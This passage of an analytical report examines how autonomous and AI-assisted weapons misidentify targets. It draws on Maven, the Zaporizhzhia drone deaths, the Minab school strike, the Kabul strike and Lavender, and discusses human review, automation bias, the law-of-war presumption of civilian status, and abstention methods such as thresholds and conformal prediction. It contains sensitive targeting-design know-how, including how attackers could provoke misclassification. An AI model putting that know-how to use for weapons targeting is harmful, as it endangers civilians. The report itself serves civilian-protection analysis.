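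The researchers altered the pictures to cause errors, so the experiments do not measure how often such errors happen by accident. They show that a machine's mistakes can differ from a person's, and that someone could try to provoke those mistakes on a battlefield.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that a human operator can act as a "fail-safe", since a person looking at the same picture would stop an attack on a school bus. They say this holds even if autonomous weapons someday make fewer errors on average than good soldiers, because the remaining errors could still include disasters that a person would have prevented.

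The argument is strong against self-targeting drones, where nobody looks at the picture before the attack. But a human check catches only errors that the person can see. A weapon's software has no class for some harmless things, such as ostriches. It labels the truck full of pipes a "rocket launcher", and an operator looking at the same 27 pixels may agree. Operators may also stop looking closely. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described approving Maven's proposals in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

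An explanation from the software might help the operator, but it can also be wrong. Amoroso and colleagues cite a study in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The software still labelled it a truck, but its explanation for the label referred only to the cloudy sky. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) raised a similar doubt in a 2016 paper on accidents with autonomous weapons. According to UNIDIR (2021), the paper suggests that teams of people and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

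### How far more data helps

Developers often reply that these are early problems that more training data will fix. For misreadings, this is largely right. After Maven's failures in Ukraine, the Americans brought in satellites, collected images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the algorithms. Manson says detection scores then started to recover, though it took time.

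Research on bad weather supports the same conclusion. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up the images before detection. Such images are becoming easier to find. HazyDet, a collection described in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), has 383,000 labelled objects in real and synthetic hazy drone images.

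Synthetic pictures can help even when real ones are scarce. Stein and colleagues, mostly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, had only 24 training pictures for each of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They used image-generating software to add camouflage, trained a detector on the original and edited pictures, and tested it on 303 real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. Average precision rose by 20.1 points for vehicles under foliage and by 14.4 points for those under netting. It rose by only 4.4 points for multi-spectral camouflage, even after they adapted the image generator with real examples.

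The test pictures were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the result may not apply to a drone's view. The difficulty was mainly in telling similar vehicles apart, since six of the seven types share features such as a barrel, turret, hull and tracks. In a war where one side has Russian T-90 tanks and the other has German Leopard 2s, confusing them could lead to an attack on friendly troops.

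Stein and colleagues also had to decide in advance which kinds of camouflage to add. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) argues that such foresight can never cover every case. An autonomous system needs data that are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to those used in its development, and war makes such data hard to get. Some failures are therefore certain, although nobody can predict what they will be. According to Popular Science, soldiers can watch for an error that testing has revealed, such as a camera mistaking trees for people, but if the tests included no radiators, they have no reason to suspect the camera until after the shooting.

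For missing classes, more data helps less. Developers can add a class for every kind of object they find, but there will always be kinds they haven't found. A statistical rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on Alan Turing's wartime work, gives a rough idea of how many. If a collection has $n$ objects, and $n_1$ kinds of object appear in it exactly once, then

$$P(\text{the next object is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

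Suppose 100,000 labelled objects include 500 kinds that appear only once. About 5 in every 1,000 objects on the next flight will then be of a kind that nobody has labelled. On a road where 10 in every 1,000 vehicles are targets, that is half as many unknown objects as targets. This estimate assumes that the next flight is over the same sort of place. Over a new region, the share of unknown objects would probably be higher.

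Self-driving cars offer some evidence that errors persist even in a field with plenty of data. Cummings (2026) found that possible false detections were the largest category of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023. In these crashes, the car brakes hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist and is hit from behind. Self-driving cars were hit from behind in half of their crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers. The evidence is indirect, since a car can also brake hard for a good reason, and the cars have had three years to improve. But armies are worse placed than car makers because, as Defense One notes, pictures of pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to collect than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles.

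### When the label is right and the use is wrong

More training pictures do little to help software judge what an object is being used for, because the missing information is usually not in the picture, as with the excavator that dug trenches one day and mended a water main the next. Suppose 1,000 pickups of the same model drive along a road, and 50 of them carry ammunition under a cover. From the air, all 1,000 look the same. However many labelled pictures the developers collect, the best software they could build would assign each pickup a 5% probability of carrying ammunition. If the commander requires a probability of at least 99% for an attack, the drone will never attack any of them. If its target profile is simply "pickup", the drone will recognise every pickup correctly, but 95% of its attacks will be on pickups that carry no ammunition.

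Context, such as where a vehicle went, can change this probability. Suppose 60% of the ammunition carriers stop at an artillery position, but only 0.5% of the other pickups do. About 30 military pickups and 5 civilian ones would then stop there, so a pickup that does has an 86% probability of carrying ammunition. That is much higher than the probability without this context, but still well below 0.99.

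Developers could also train software on context, by using longer videos or adding information from other sensors. This can work if the way an object is used leaves a visible trace. For instance, the aerial images in Tsourveloudis's test have separate classes for working and idle chimneys, which software can distinguish by the smoke. But a man on a phone looks much the same whether he is reporting troop positions or talking to his sister. To train software to tell the difference, developers would need many videos of phone calls in which they knew what each man was saying. Otherwise the labels would be guesses, and the software would reproduce them. Fighters can also deliberately behave like civilians.

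The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia may have been an error of this kind. Investigators think the drone most likely picked out the propane tanks. If so, its software may have correctly recognised them as fuel tanks, but that would not have established whether they were military or civilian.

People also misjudge how objects are being used, as in the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, when American forces killed ten civilians without using Maven. They can also rely on context that was once right but is out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had once been inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, but Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found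 that a wall had separated them by 2016. The school also had its own website. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the military had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Better image recognition on board would not have corrected the mistake, because a missile sent to coordinates does not have to recognise anything.

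## What errors have been recorded, and do people make fewer?

The best-documented killing of civilians by a self-targeting drone is the strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Nothing published so far shows that the drone's software mistook one object for another, although Digital Trends introduced the strike with a warning that AI can make mistakes. People have made many such mistakes without software, though it is hard to say how often.

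### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

Russian operators launched about six Molniya drones, a mass-produced fixed-wing type, towards a petrol station in the city, 14 kilometres from the front line. None was transmitting radio signals. As one approached, its software selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. According to Hindustan Times, it hit an apartment block's wall instead, and the explosion caught people who had taken cover there. Three of them died of their injuries: Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting.

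Nearly everything public about the strike comes from a New York Times investigation of 24 August, which relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, lists their reasons for thinking that nobody was steering the drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found that they carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. The module was unencrypted, so specialists could read its contents. They found terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed what kinds of object it could recognise and attack.

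The missing antenna proves little because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without one could be following a programmed route, and the terrain images would fit that explanation too. The code is better evidence, because a drone that only flies to coordinates doesn't need to recognise propane tanks. But code only shows what a drone could do, and none of these accounts mentions a video or log of the final seconds that would show what happened.

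It is also unclear how much investigators recovered from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza says the unencrypted module came from the drone that struck the city, and the Czech broadcaster ČT24 describes the wreck as unexpectedly well preserved. But that drone exploded, and Meduza says the New York Times article does not show its wreckage. The reporters photographed modules from two similar drones that had failed to detonate. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that it makes these modules, but the account of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side.

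Ukrainians had reported such drones before the deaths. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya with no control antenna, "only a camera and a computer", according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He had previously seen that arrangement only on the V2U, another Russian drone, which he believes Russia uses to train its neural network. These reports make it unlikely that Ukraine invented the story to explain the deaths.

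If the account is right, the software probably recognised what its developers had trained it to attack, but the drone failed to reach it. That would be a guidance failure, which can also happen to a piloted drone. The software could instead have made a recognition error, either losing the tanks as the drone approached or locking on to something else. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, believes that the developers trained the system in virtual reality, and a real petrol station may look different from a simulated one.

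The more serious problem arose before launch, when somebody included petrol-station equipment in the target profile. According to local officials cited by Rzeczpospolita, the Russian tests around Zaporizhzhia targeted petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military objects. A depot that fuels an army can be a military objective, but an ordinary petrol station in a city is normally a civilian object. Better recognition would not have protected the people near this one, because it would have made the drone more likely to find the tanks.

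The accounts differ on how much the operators left to the software. Hindustan Times reports that they sent the drone to an area without designating a target. According to The Insider, they directed it to a specific petrol station, a civilian site, and the software chose only which part of it to hit. If so, the drone would come close to what the U.S. Department of Defense calls semi-autonomous, since the tanks at one chosen station resemble a "specific target group". Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said that "machines are making decisions to strike", but in The Insider's account the operators made the larger decision of which site to attack.

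Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, according to Hindustan Times. ČT24 quotes her more cautiously, as saying that it "would be" the first, and Rzeczpospolita adds the condition that the findings hold up. Her claim covers only Russian drones. Ukraine has tested self-targeting drones against fuel storage sites and military equipment in Crimea, according to Digital Trends. Ukraine's former defence minister says those tests killed no civilians, but he was speaking for the side that ran them.

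### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab is better evidence of how people and software can fail together, although it involved no onboard image recognition. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two missiles hit the building and its grounds, and gives a toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. The UN and Iranian figure is higher, at 168.

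Early accounts blamed people alone. Former military officials cited by Military Times said that "humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had curated the outdated data fed into the military's targeting platform. This platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Recognising objects in images is only one of its functions.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation have since anonymously described a longer chain of failures. The main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to that database. The targeting staff also used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

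The seven-year-old imagery would date from about 2019, but the wall between the school and the base was already standing by then, and a commercial satellite picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it was too coarse, or nobody looked at it closely enough.

The Pentagon had cut several of its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, so most of the people who might have looked more closely had lost their jobs. The team at Central Command, which carried out the attack, went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site. The Los Angeles Times adds that it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

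The officials also blamed over-reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

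Outdated data remains the best-supported cause, because anyone can check the satellite pictures. The evidence that staff relied too heavily on Maven is weaker, since it comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. Those officials may prefer to blame a software product, and Palantir has reasons to defend it. Both explanations can be true. If staff assumed that Maven would catch outdated data, they had less reason to check for it themselves, and this could have happened even if Maven worked as Palantir designed it.

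The Pentagon has not published its findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October 2026 that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, although people involved said it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way. A House defence bill would require it to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion.

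In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission, whose report is not binding, concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

### The human record

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone crew mistakenly killed ten civilians, including seven children. No image-recognition software had prompted the error. The crew had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the containers that the Americans took for explosives held water.

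The Air Force's inspector general, who reviewed the strike, blamed confirmation bias among other things. Once the Americans believed they were following an attacker, they read each ordinary stop as part of his preparations. Eight hours of video therefore did not prevent the strike on Ahmadi, and may have made the Americans more confident. Soldiers can use context that a target profile leaves out, but they can also misread that context to fit a mistaken belief.

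The Kabul strike was an extreme case of a common problem. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, US forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, just after a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. A helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because they thought they were preventing an attack.

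Soldiers also mistake their own side for the enemy. Friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties during the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. Machines contributed to some of these errors, since CNA's examples include a Patriot missile battery that shot down a US Navy aircraft.

CNA concludes that having a person at the trigger does not remove the risk to civilians. The evidence supports this, but it does not show that software would do better. A drone's camera would have recorded the same girls bending over the grass, and a detector whose only human class is "soldier" could not have classified them correctly.

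The "about half" figure also doesn't measure how often soldiers misidentify targets. It is the share of civilian casualties that came from misidentification, and an error rate would require the total number of attacks. Suppose a force harms civilians in 100 attacks, 50 of them because somebody misidentified the target. Those 50 are 0.5% of its attacks if it carried out 10,000 in all, and 10% if it carried out 500. A weapon that wrongly attacked civilians in 2% of its strikes would be worse than the soldiers in the first case and much better than those in the second.

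The human error rate can also change. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan did some of the critical targeting work earlier, so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. For example, its staff used surveillance to learn what normal civilian life looked like in an area before an operation. CNA found that these measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. A comparison between drones and people should therefore specify which people, and it is fairer to use a force that takes such measures.

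Misidentification is also only part of the problem. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a later CNA report, drew on several thousand incidents of civilian harm. In one pattern it describes, forces fixate on a target and fail to notice civilians who have just come near it. In another, they follow a suspicious vehicle, lose it briefly and start following a civilian one instead. More accurate weapons help with some kinds of harm, but not when the attacker has mistaken civilians for a target.

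### Are analysts more accurate than Maven?

People did better than military software in one published comparison that used the same measure for both. Human analysts were 84% accurate and Maven was roughly 60% accurate, according to Military Times.

The comparison is hard to interpret. Military Times describes the task only as identifying objects. It does not say when the test took place, which objects were involved, or whether the analysts saw the same pictures as the software and had the same amount of time. It also does not say how far the analysts' accuracy falls in bad weather, as Maven's does. The software has probably changed since 2024.

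Even in a fair test, the more accurate method could lead to more wrongful attacks, because accuracy counts missed targets and false alarms equally. Suppose 50 of 100 vehicles are military and the rest are civilian. Cautious software reports 10 of the military vehicles and no civilian ones, so it classifies 60 vehicles correctly and its accuracy is 60%. An analyst reports all 50 military vehicles but also 16 civilian ones, for an accuracy of 84%. If a weapon attacked every reported vehicle, the analyst's reports would lead to 16 wrongful attacks and the software's to none. Maven's errors may follow a different pattern, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to rule this one out.

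Military Times cites the Maven figures to support the remark by Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets. But Matviyuk was talking about missed targets, not wrongful attacks. He thinks autonomous targeting works well in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His company still leaves the final decision to an operator, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow", and so does every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times.

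The analysts are also the wrong comparison for a self-targeting drone, because they work at a desk and can call up another picture. The pilot of an attack drone watches shaky video for a few seconds, and the link may fail before he can decide. If jamming has already cut the link, the alternative to letting the software select the target may be not attacking, or shelling the whole area. Whether the drone is safer for civilians depends on which of these it replaces, and there are no published error rates for that comparison.

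### Does a human check help?

If a person has to approve each target that the software proposes, the chance of a wrong attack is

$$P(\text{wrong attack}) = P(\text{software proposes a non-target}) \times P(\text{person approves} \mid \text{software proposes a non-target})$$

The second probability, the share of the software's wrong proposals that the person approves, is the one that matters for judging the check. It can be much higher than the same person's error rate when working alone.

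In the earlier example of a road with few military vehicles, the software makes 9 correct reports and about 50 wrong ones. Suppose the person approves 90% of the correct reports.

| Share of wrong proposals the person approves | Wrong attacks | Correct attacks | Share of attacks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 80% | 40 | 8.1 | 17% |
| 20% | 10 | 8.1 | 45% |
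| 5% | 2.5 | 8.1 | 76% |

An attentive person with a clear view prevents nearly all of the wrong attacks that the system proposes. The army can also say that a human made every decision when the reviewer approves four in five of them, but that reviewer prevents only one in five.

One reason people approve wrong proposals is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It can lead someone to accept a wrong answer. The officer who described clicking "Accept" through a series of Maven's proposals may have done this, though the proposals may also have been good. The bias can also lead someone to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence about Minab seem to have made this second kind of error, if the unnamed officials are right. Neither anecdote shows how common the bias is among soldiers.

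Time pressure probably makes the problem worse. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Staff had prepared many of these targets beforehand and worked in parallel, so the average does not measure how long they considered each one. But the investigators' sources say the order for such a large opening attack left less time to finalise the targets.

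Speed also affects the total number of errors. A slower process that produced 100 attacks with a 10% error rate would result in 10 wrong attacks, while a faster one that produced 1,000 with a 4% error rate would result in 40. A military could truthfully report that software had more than halved its error rate even though it hit four times as many wrong targets. Its defenders could answer that the extra attacks might end the war sooner, but the software's accuracy cannot settle that question of strategy.

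The best-known reports on how long people spend on each decision concern Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender marked people as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. The magazine's sources said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

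The Israeli military disputes this description. According to Hindustan Times, it told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the software or the records of approvals. Part of the dispute may be over wording, because a database that cross-references sources and ranks the results could look to its users like a system that identifies people.

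If the officers' account is accurate, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. Checking that a target is a man catches an error only when Lavender has marked a woman, or when a woman is using a marked man's phone. A male teacher wrongly marked by the software would pass this check even if the officer spent an hour on it. To catch that error, the officer would need information the software had not used, such as a report from someone who knows the man.

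A check therefore helps most when the person knows something the software does not, which is often not the case. According to Military Times, Maven also drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from that draft sees the facts the system selected and may never learn what it left out. In Minab, a reviewer could have found the school with a recent satellite picture or a web search, but not by rereading the target file, which showed only the Revolutionary Guard facility.

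Lewis and Ilachinski propose that software should check people as well. It could alert a crew when someone new walks into the target area, compare the picture used to estimate civilian harm with a more recent one, or warn that the vehicle on the screen is not the one the crew was following earlier. It could also look for a red cross or red crescent, as Australia's armed forces have tried in field experiments. They apply these ideas to the drone strike in Kabul and conclude that such tools might have helped prevent it.

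This is a better use of imperfect recognition than letting it choose targets. If software can only warn against a strike, a false alarm wastes time or lets a target escape, while a correct warning may save a family. Even software that notices only a third of the civilians a crew overlooks would help if the crew kept looking as carefully as before. But the crew may stop looking, as the staff at Central Command reportedly did when they trusted Maven to find old data. For example, a crew might notice 80% of the civilians in a target area on its own, but only 60% when it relies on the software. If the software then caught a third of those the crew missed, the total would be about 73%, which is lower than the crew would have achieved alone.

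### What nobody has published

No military publishes how often drones that choose their own targets make wrongful attacks. In 2018, CNA recommended that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. It added that if autonomous weapons did so less often, the legal duty to take precautions might even favour using them. That argument is reasonable, but eight years later nobody outside the armed forces has the data to test it.

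The number of known accidents is no substitute. Ukraine's former defence minister says that the tests in Crimea killed no civilians, but what this is worth depends on how many attacks there were. If the true rate of wrongful attacks is $p$, and attacks are independent, the chance of $n$ attacks without a single wrongful one is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 attacks with no civilian deaths, the true share of attacks that kill civilians could still plausibly be as high as 10%. It would take about 300 attacks without a civilian death to show with the same confidence that the share is below 1%.

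Comparing drones with people would take far more data. If 2% of soldiers' attacks and 1% of drones' attacks were mistaken, a study would need about 2,300 attacks of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The attacks would also have to take place in similar conditions. Sensible commanders will first try new weapons where there are few civilians, as CNA recommends. The drones would then look safer than soldiers fighting in a city, even if their software were worse at identifying targets.

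Somebody would also have to find out what each attack hit. With a piloted drone, somebody usually saw the target and may have a recording. A self-targeting drone without a radio link sends nothing back, so its operators may not know what it attacked. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code only because the module was unencrypted, and Russia can easily start encrypting them. Drones that explode tend to destroy their own computers, so investigators are more likely to recover a working module from a drone that failed to detonate than from one that killed somebody.

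## What should the weapon do when it is unsure?

Under the law of war, an attacker who doubts whether somebody is a civilian must treat that person as one (Additional Protocol I, Article 50(1)). Article 52(3) similarly requires attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that objects such as houses, schools and places of worship are not being used for military purposes. A drone can follow these rules only if its software can indicate when a classification is uncertain and the drone has a safe action to take in that case.

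### Whom the rule binds

The rule for objects, Article 52(3), covers only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, and these do not include means of transport or communication facilities, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), an article by two law professors at the US Military Academy. The rule may therefore not cover a pickup truck that a drone's operators are unsure about, but the doubt usually extends to the driver, whom Article 50(1) protects.

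By 2023, 177 states had ratified the protocol, but the United States had not. States outside the treaty are bound only if the rule is also customary law, meaning that states generally follow it because they believe they must. Articles of War calls the rule's customary status unsettled. Militaries rarely publish how they choose targets, and when a treaty member gives people the benefit of the doubt, outsiders can't easily tell whether it does so because of the treaty or custom.

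Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that any such presumption existed. The Pentagon argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than battle allows and would encourage defenders to hide among civilians. The 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The two professors object that this goes further than the treaty, because the presumption applies even when nobody has any doubt.

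For a self-targeting drone, the broader American version of the presumption seems better. Software can register doubt only if its developers have built a way to measure it, so a rule that applies only in cases of doubt would restrict the crudest software least. A presumption that applies from the start requires a positive reason for every attack.

### What would count as doubt?

A confidence score below 100% can't by itself count as doubt, because then the drone could never attack. According to Lawfare, an American legal publication, no authority or scholar claims that any doubt rules out an attack, though some levels of doubt would be incompatible with a decision in good faith. The law does not put a number on those levels. In another Articles of War article, a military lawyer complains that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that lawyers cannot tell a commander how much certainty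 overcomes the presumption. A drone's developers have to choose a level anyway, because the software needs a threshold.

Some states let the required certainty vary. Britain applies the presumption of civilian status only in cases of "substantial doubt", and Norway's manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not carrying it out. Norway's approach resembles the threshold rule from decision theory, in which the required probability falls as the consequences of missing a target become more serious. A calibrated score could therefore measure doubt about an object's class.

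A score for how likely an object is to be an excavator would not measure doubt about whether it is a military object. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false. Suppose the target profile treats every excavator as a military object. The software would report a target whether the excavator was digging trenches or repairing a water main, so even a correct report would fail Nozick's test, whatever threshold was set on the score.

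### Refusing low scores

The simplest form of abstention is to hold fire on every detection that scores below a threshold. Suppose that out of 100 detections, 60 score above the threshold and 1 of those is wrong, while 40 score below it and 10 of those are wrong. Holding fire on the low-scoring group avoids 10 of the 11 wrong detections and gives up 30 real targets. Holding fire on 40 detections chosen at random would avoid only about 4 wrong ones and give up about 36 real targets, so the scores help.

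If the drone refuses the low group, it gives up three real targets for each wrong detection it avoids, so refusing is worthwhile if a wrong attack is more than three times as bad as a miss. In the high group, 1 in 60 detections is wrong, so refusing gives up 59 real targets for each wrong detection avoided. A commander who considers a wrong attack 99 times as bad as a miss should therefore refuse the high group too.

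This method assumes that wrong detections tend to get low scores. If 8 of the 11 errors were in the high group, refusing the low group would avoid only 3 errors and give up 37 real targets. The US Air Force's experimental program shows that errors can get high scores. It reported about 90% confidence in answers that were mostly wrong, so a high threshold would not necessarily have stopped those errors.

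### Recognising the unfamiliar

Developers can also test whether an object resembles anything in the training data. The formula that turns raw scores into percentages discards their overall level, which is why the earlier raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 and of −8, −10 and −10 both gave 79% for "tank". One test recovers that level by calculating

$$E = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

where the $z_k$ are the raw scores. $E$ is about 2.2 in the first case and −7.8 in the second. The developers calculate $E$ for many familiar objects and choose a cut-off that, say, 95% of them exceed. The drone then holds fire on anything below the cut-off.

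The test relies on unfamiliar objects producing unusual scores. But a network learns features that separate its own classes from each other, and a new object can have those features too. If the cut-off is 0, a combine harvester with raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 passes as familiar. The cut-off fixes the percentage of familiar objects the drone refuses, here 5%, but not the percentage of unfamiliar ones it catches. The developers can't fully measure the latter because they have no complete sample of the objects they left out.

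Snow or fog may make even an ordinary tank look unfamiliar. The drone would then hold fire most of the time, which protects civilians but gives commanders a reason to loosen the cut-off or switch off the test.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each object a set of possible classes instead of a single class, with a limit on how often the set leaves out the true one. The developers begin with $n$ labelled objects that they did not use in training. For each object, they calculate

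$$s_i = 1 - p_i(\text{true class})$$

where $p_i$ is the score the software gave to the correct class. A large $s_i$ means the software did badly on that object. If the developers will accept an error rate of $\alpha$, they sort these values from smallest to largest and take number

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

in the list, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 objects and an error rate of 5%, this is the 95th value. Suppose it is 0.8. On the mission, the software then keeps every class that scores at least 0.2.

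A vehicle that scores 0.70 for tank, 0.25 for truck and 0.05 for car gets the set "tank or truck", so the drone holds fire. A vehicle that scores 0.90 for tank, 0.07 for truck and 0.03 for car gets only "tank", so the drone may attack if its other rules allow it. At least 95% of the sets should contain the true class.

However, even when this guarantee holds, far fewer than 95% of attacks may be right. On a road with 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, the method allows 50 wrong sets, and all 50 could belong to civilian trucks and contain only "tank". Even if the drone recognised every real tank, 50 of its 60 attacks would be wrong.

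Developers can reduce this problem by setting a separate error rate for civilian vehicles. If the set should omit the true class for no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, they need at least 999 labelled examples, because with fewer the method has to return every class. Each example must be a different vehicle, since 999 frames of one truck add little more than a single picture.

The guarantee also assumes that the objects on the mission appear in the same mix and conditions as the labelled ones. A new region, a snowfall or an enemy decoy can break that assumption without any change the drone's operators can see. If the software has no class for combine harvesters, no set it produces for one can contain the right answer.

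### Another sensor or another look

A drone with a thermal camera and an ordinary one can be set to attack only when both report a target. Suppose each camera is as accurate as the software in the earlier road example, which made 9 correct reports and about 50 wrong ones. If the two cameras make errors independently, both will report the same target correctly 8.1 times and wrongly 2.5 times on average, which raises precision from 15% to 77%.

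But both cameras view the same truck, so they can make the same mistake. A load of pipes can resemble launch tubes in either image, and a civilian truck's engine is as warm as an army truck's. If the thermal camera repeats 40% of the ordinary camera's false alarms, about 20 wrong reports remain and precision is only 29%.

Devitt describes a drone that normally relies on its own image recognition, a human operator and separate intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, the drone has only its own camera and software. These may not be enough to justify an attack, so the drone may have to withdraw.

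A second look from another angle helps when the view caused the error. From the side, a camera may see the wheels or the open ends of the pipes. A second look does not help when the software has no class for the object, or when the object's use is in question. It also takes time. A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes about 10 seconds to fly a half-circle with a radius of 100 metres. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 175 metres in that time, and the tracking program could then pick up a different truck.

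Developers must also limit how many looks the drone takes. If it circles until one look produces a high enough score, each extra look, like each extra video frame, adds another chance of a false alarm. It is safer to fix the number of looks in advance and count the low scores as well as the high ones.

### Warning people and reading their response

None of these methods detects intent. A soldier at a checkpoint can test a person's intent by giving a warning, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has studied whether drones could help do the same. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root described the project, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy, in a 2019 interview for the Defense Systems article *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?*

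Root's example was a van speeding towards a checkpoint at 55 miles an hour. Soldiers have about 15 seconds to work out whether it is full of explosives or children, and it looks the same from outside either way. They put out a stop sign, then perhaps send up a flare or fire warning shots, and the driver's response to each gives them more information. In the city version, a drone might tell people that American forces were approaching and suggest that they go indoors. If somebody stayed outside, it could shine a laser on the ground or play a popping sound. Root said the software would never do this on its own, and that the aim was to give soldiers more information before they met anyone.

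The value of a warning depends on how differently attackers and other people respond to it. Suppose 1 in 100 approaching drivers is an attacker, and that 90% of attackers ignore a warning but only 10% of other drivers do. A driver who ignores one warning has about an 8% chance of being an attacker. If responses to successive warnings were independent, the chance would rise to 88% after three ignored warnings.

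The warnings usually aren't independent. A deaf driver who misses a shouted warning will also miss a horn. If everyone who ignores the first warning also ignores the next two, the probability stays at 8%. A warning through a different sense, such as a flare after a shout, can distinguish a deaf driver from a hostile one, but it may not help a driver who panics and accelerates, or one who doesn't understand the signals.

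Fear makes it especially difficult for an attack drone to judge people by their reactions. In a war where drones kill people every day, a farmer and a soldier may both run for a ditch when they see one overhead. Other people may freeze, which looks like refusing an order to move. Root said that people who are angry under interrogation are often innocent, and that somebody having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone. He accepted that the project could end up "terrorizing the population". Attackers can also learn how the drone tests people and obey every sign until they are close.

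Root was inconsistent about how much a response proves. He said that anyone left outside after the warnings "would then have hostile intent", but shortly afterwards he said that such people might have a very good reason to be there. The second view is right. He also said there was little data on how people respond to drones, and that he wasn't convinced the project would work. Probing therefore looks more useful for moving civilians out of danger than for deciding whom to attack.

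### When a civilian arrives late

Doubt can also arise after the drone has correctly identified a target, if someone then walks up to the target. Lewis and Ilachinski propose alerting the crew when this happens. A self-targeting drone has no crew to alert, so it would have to stop the attack itself when it detects the person.

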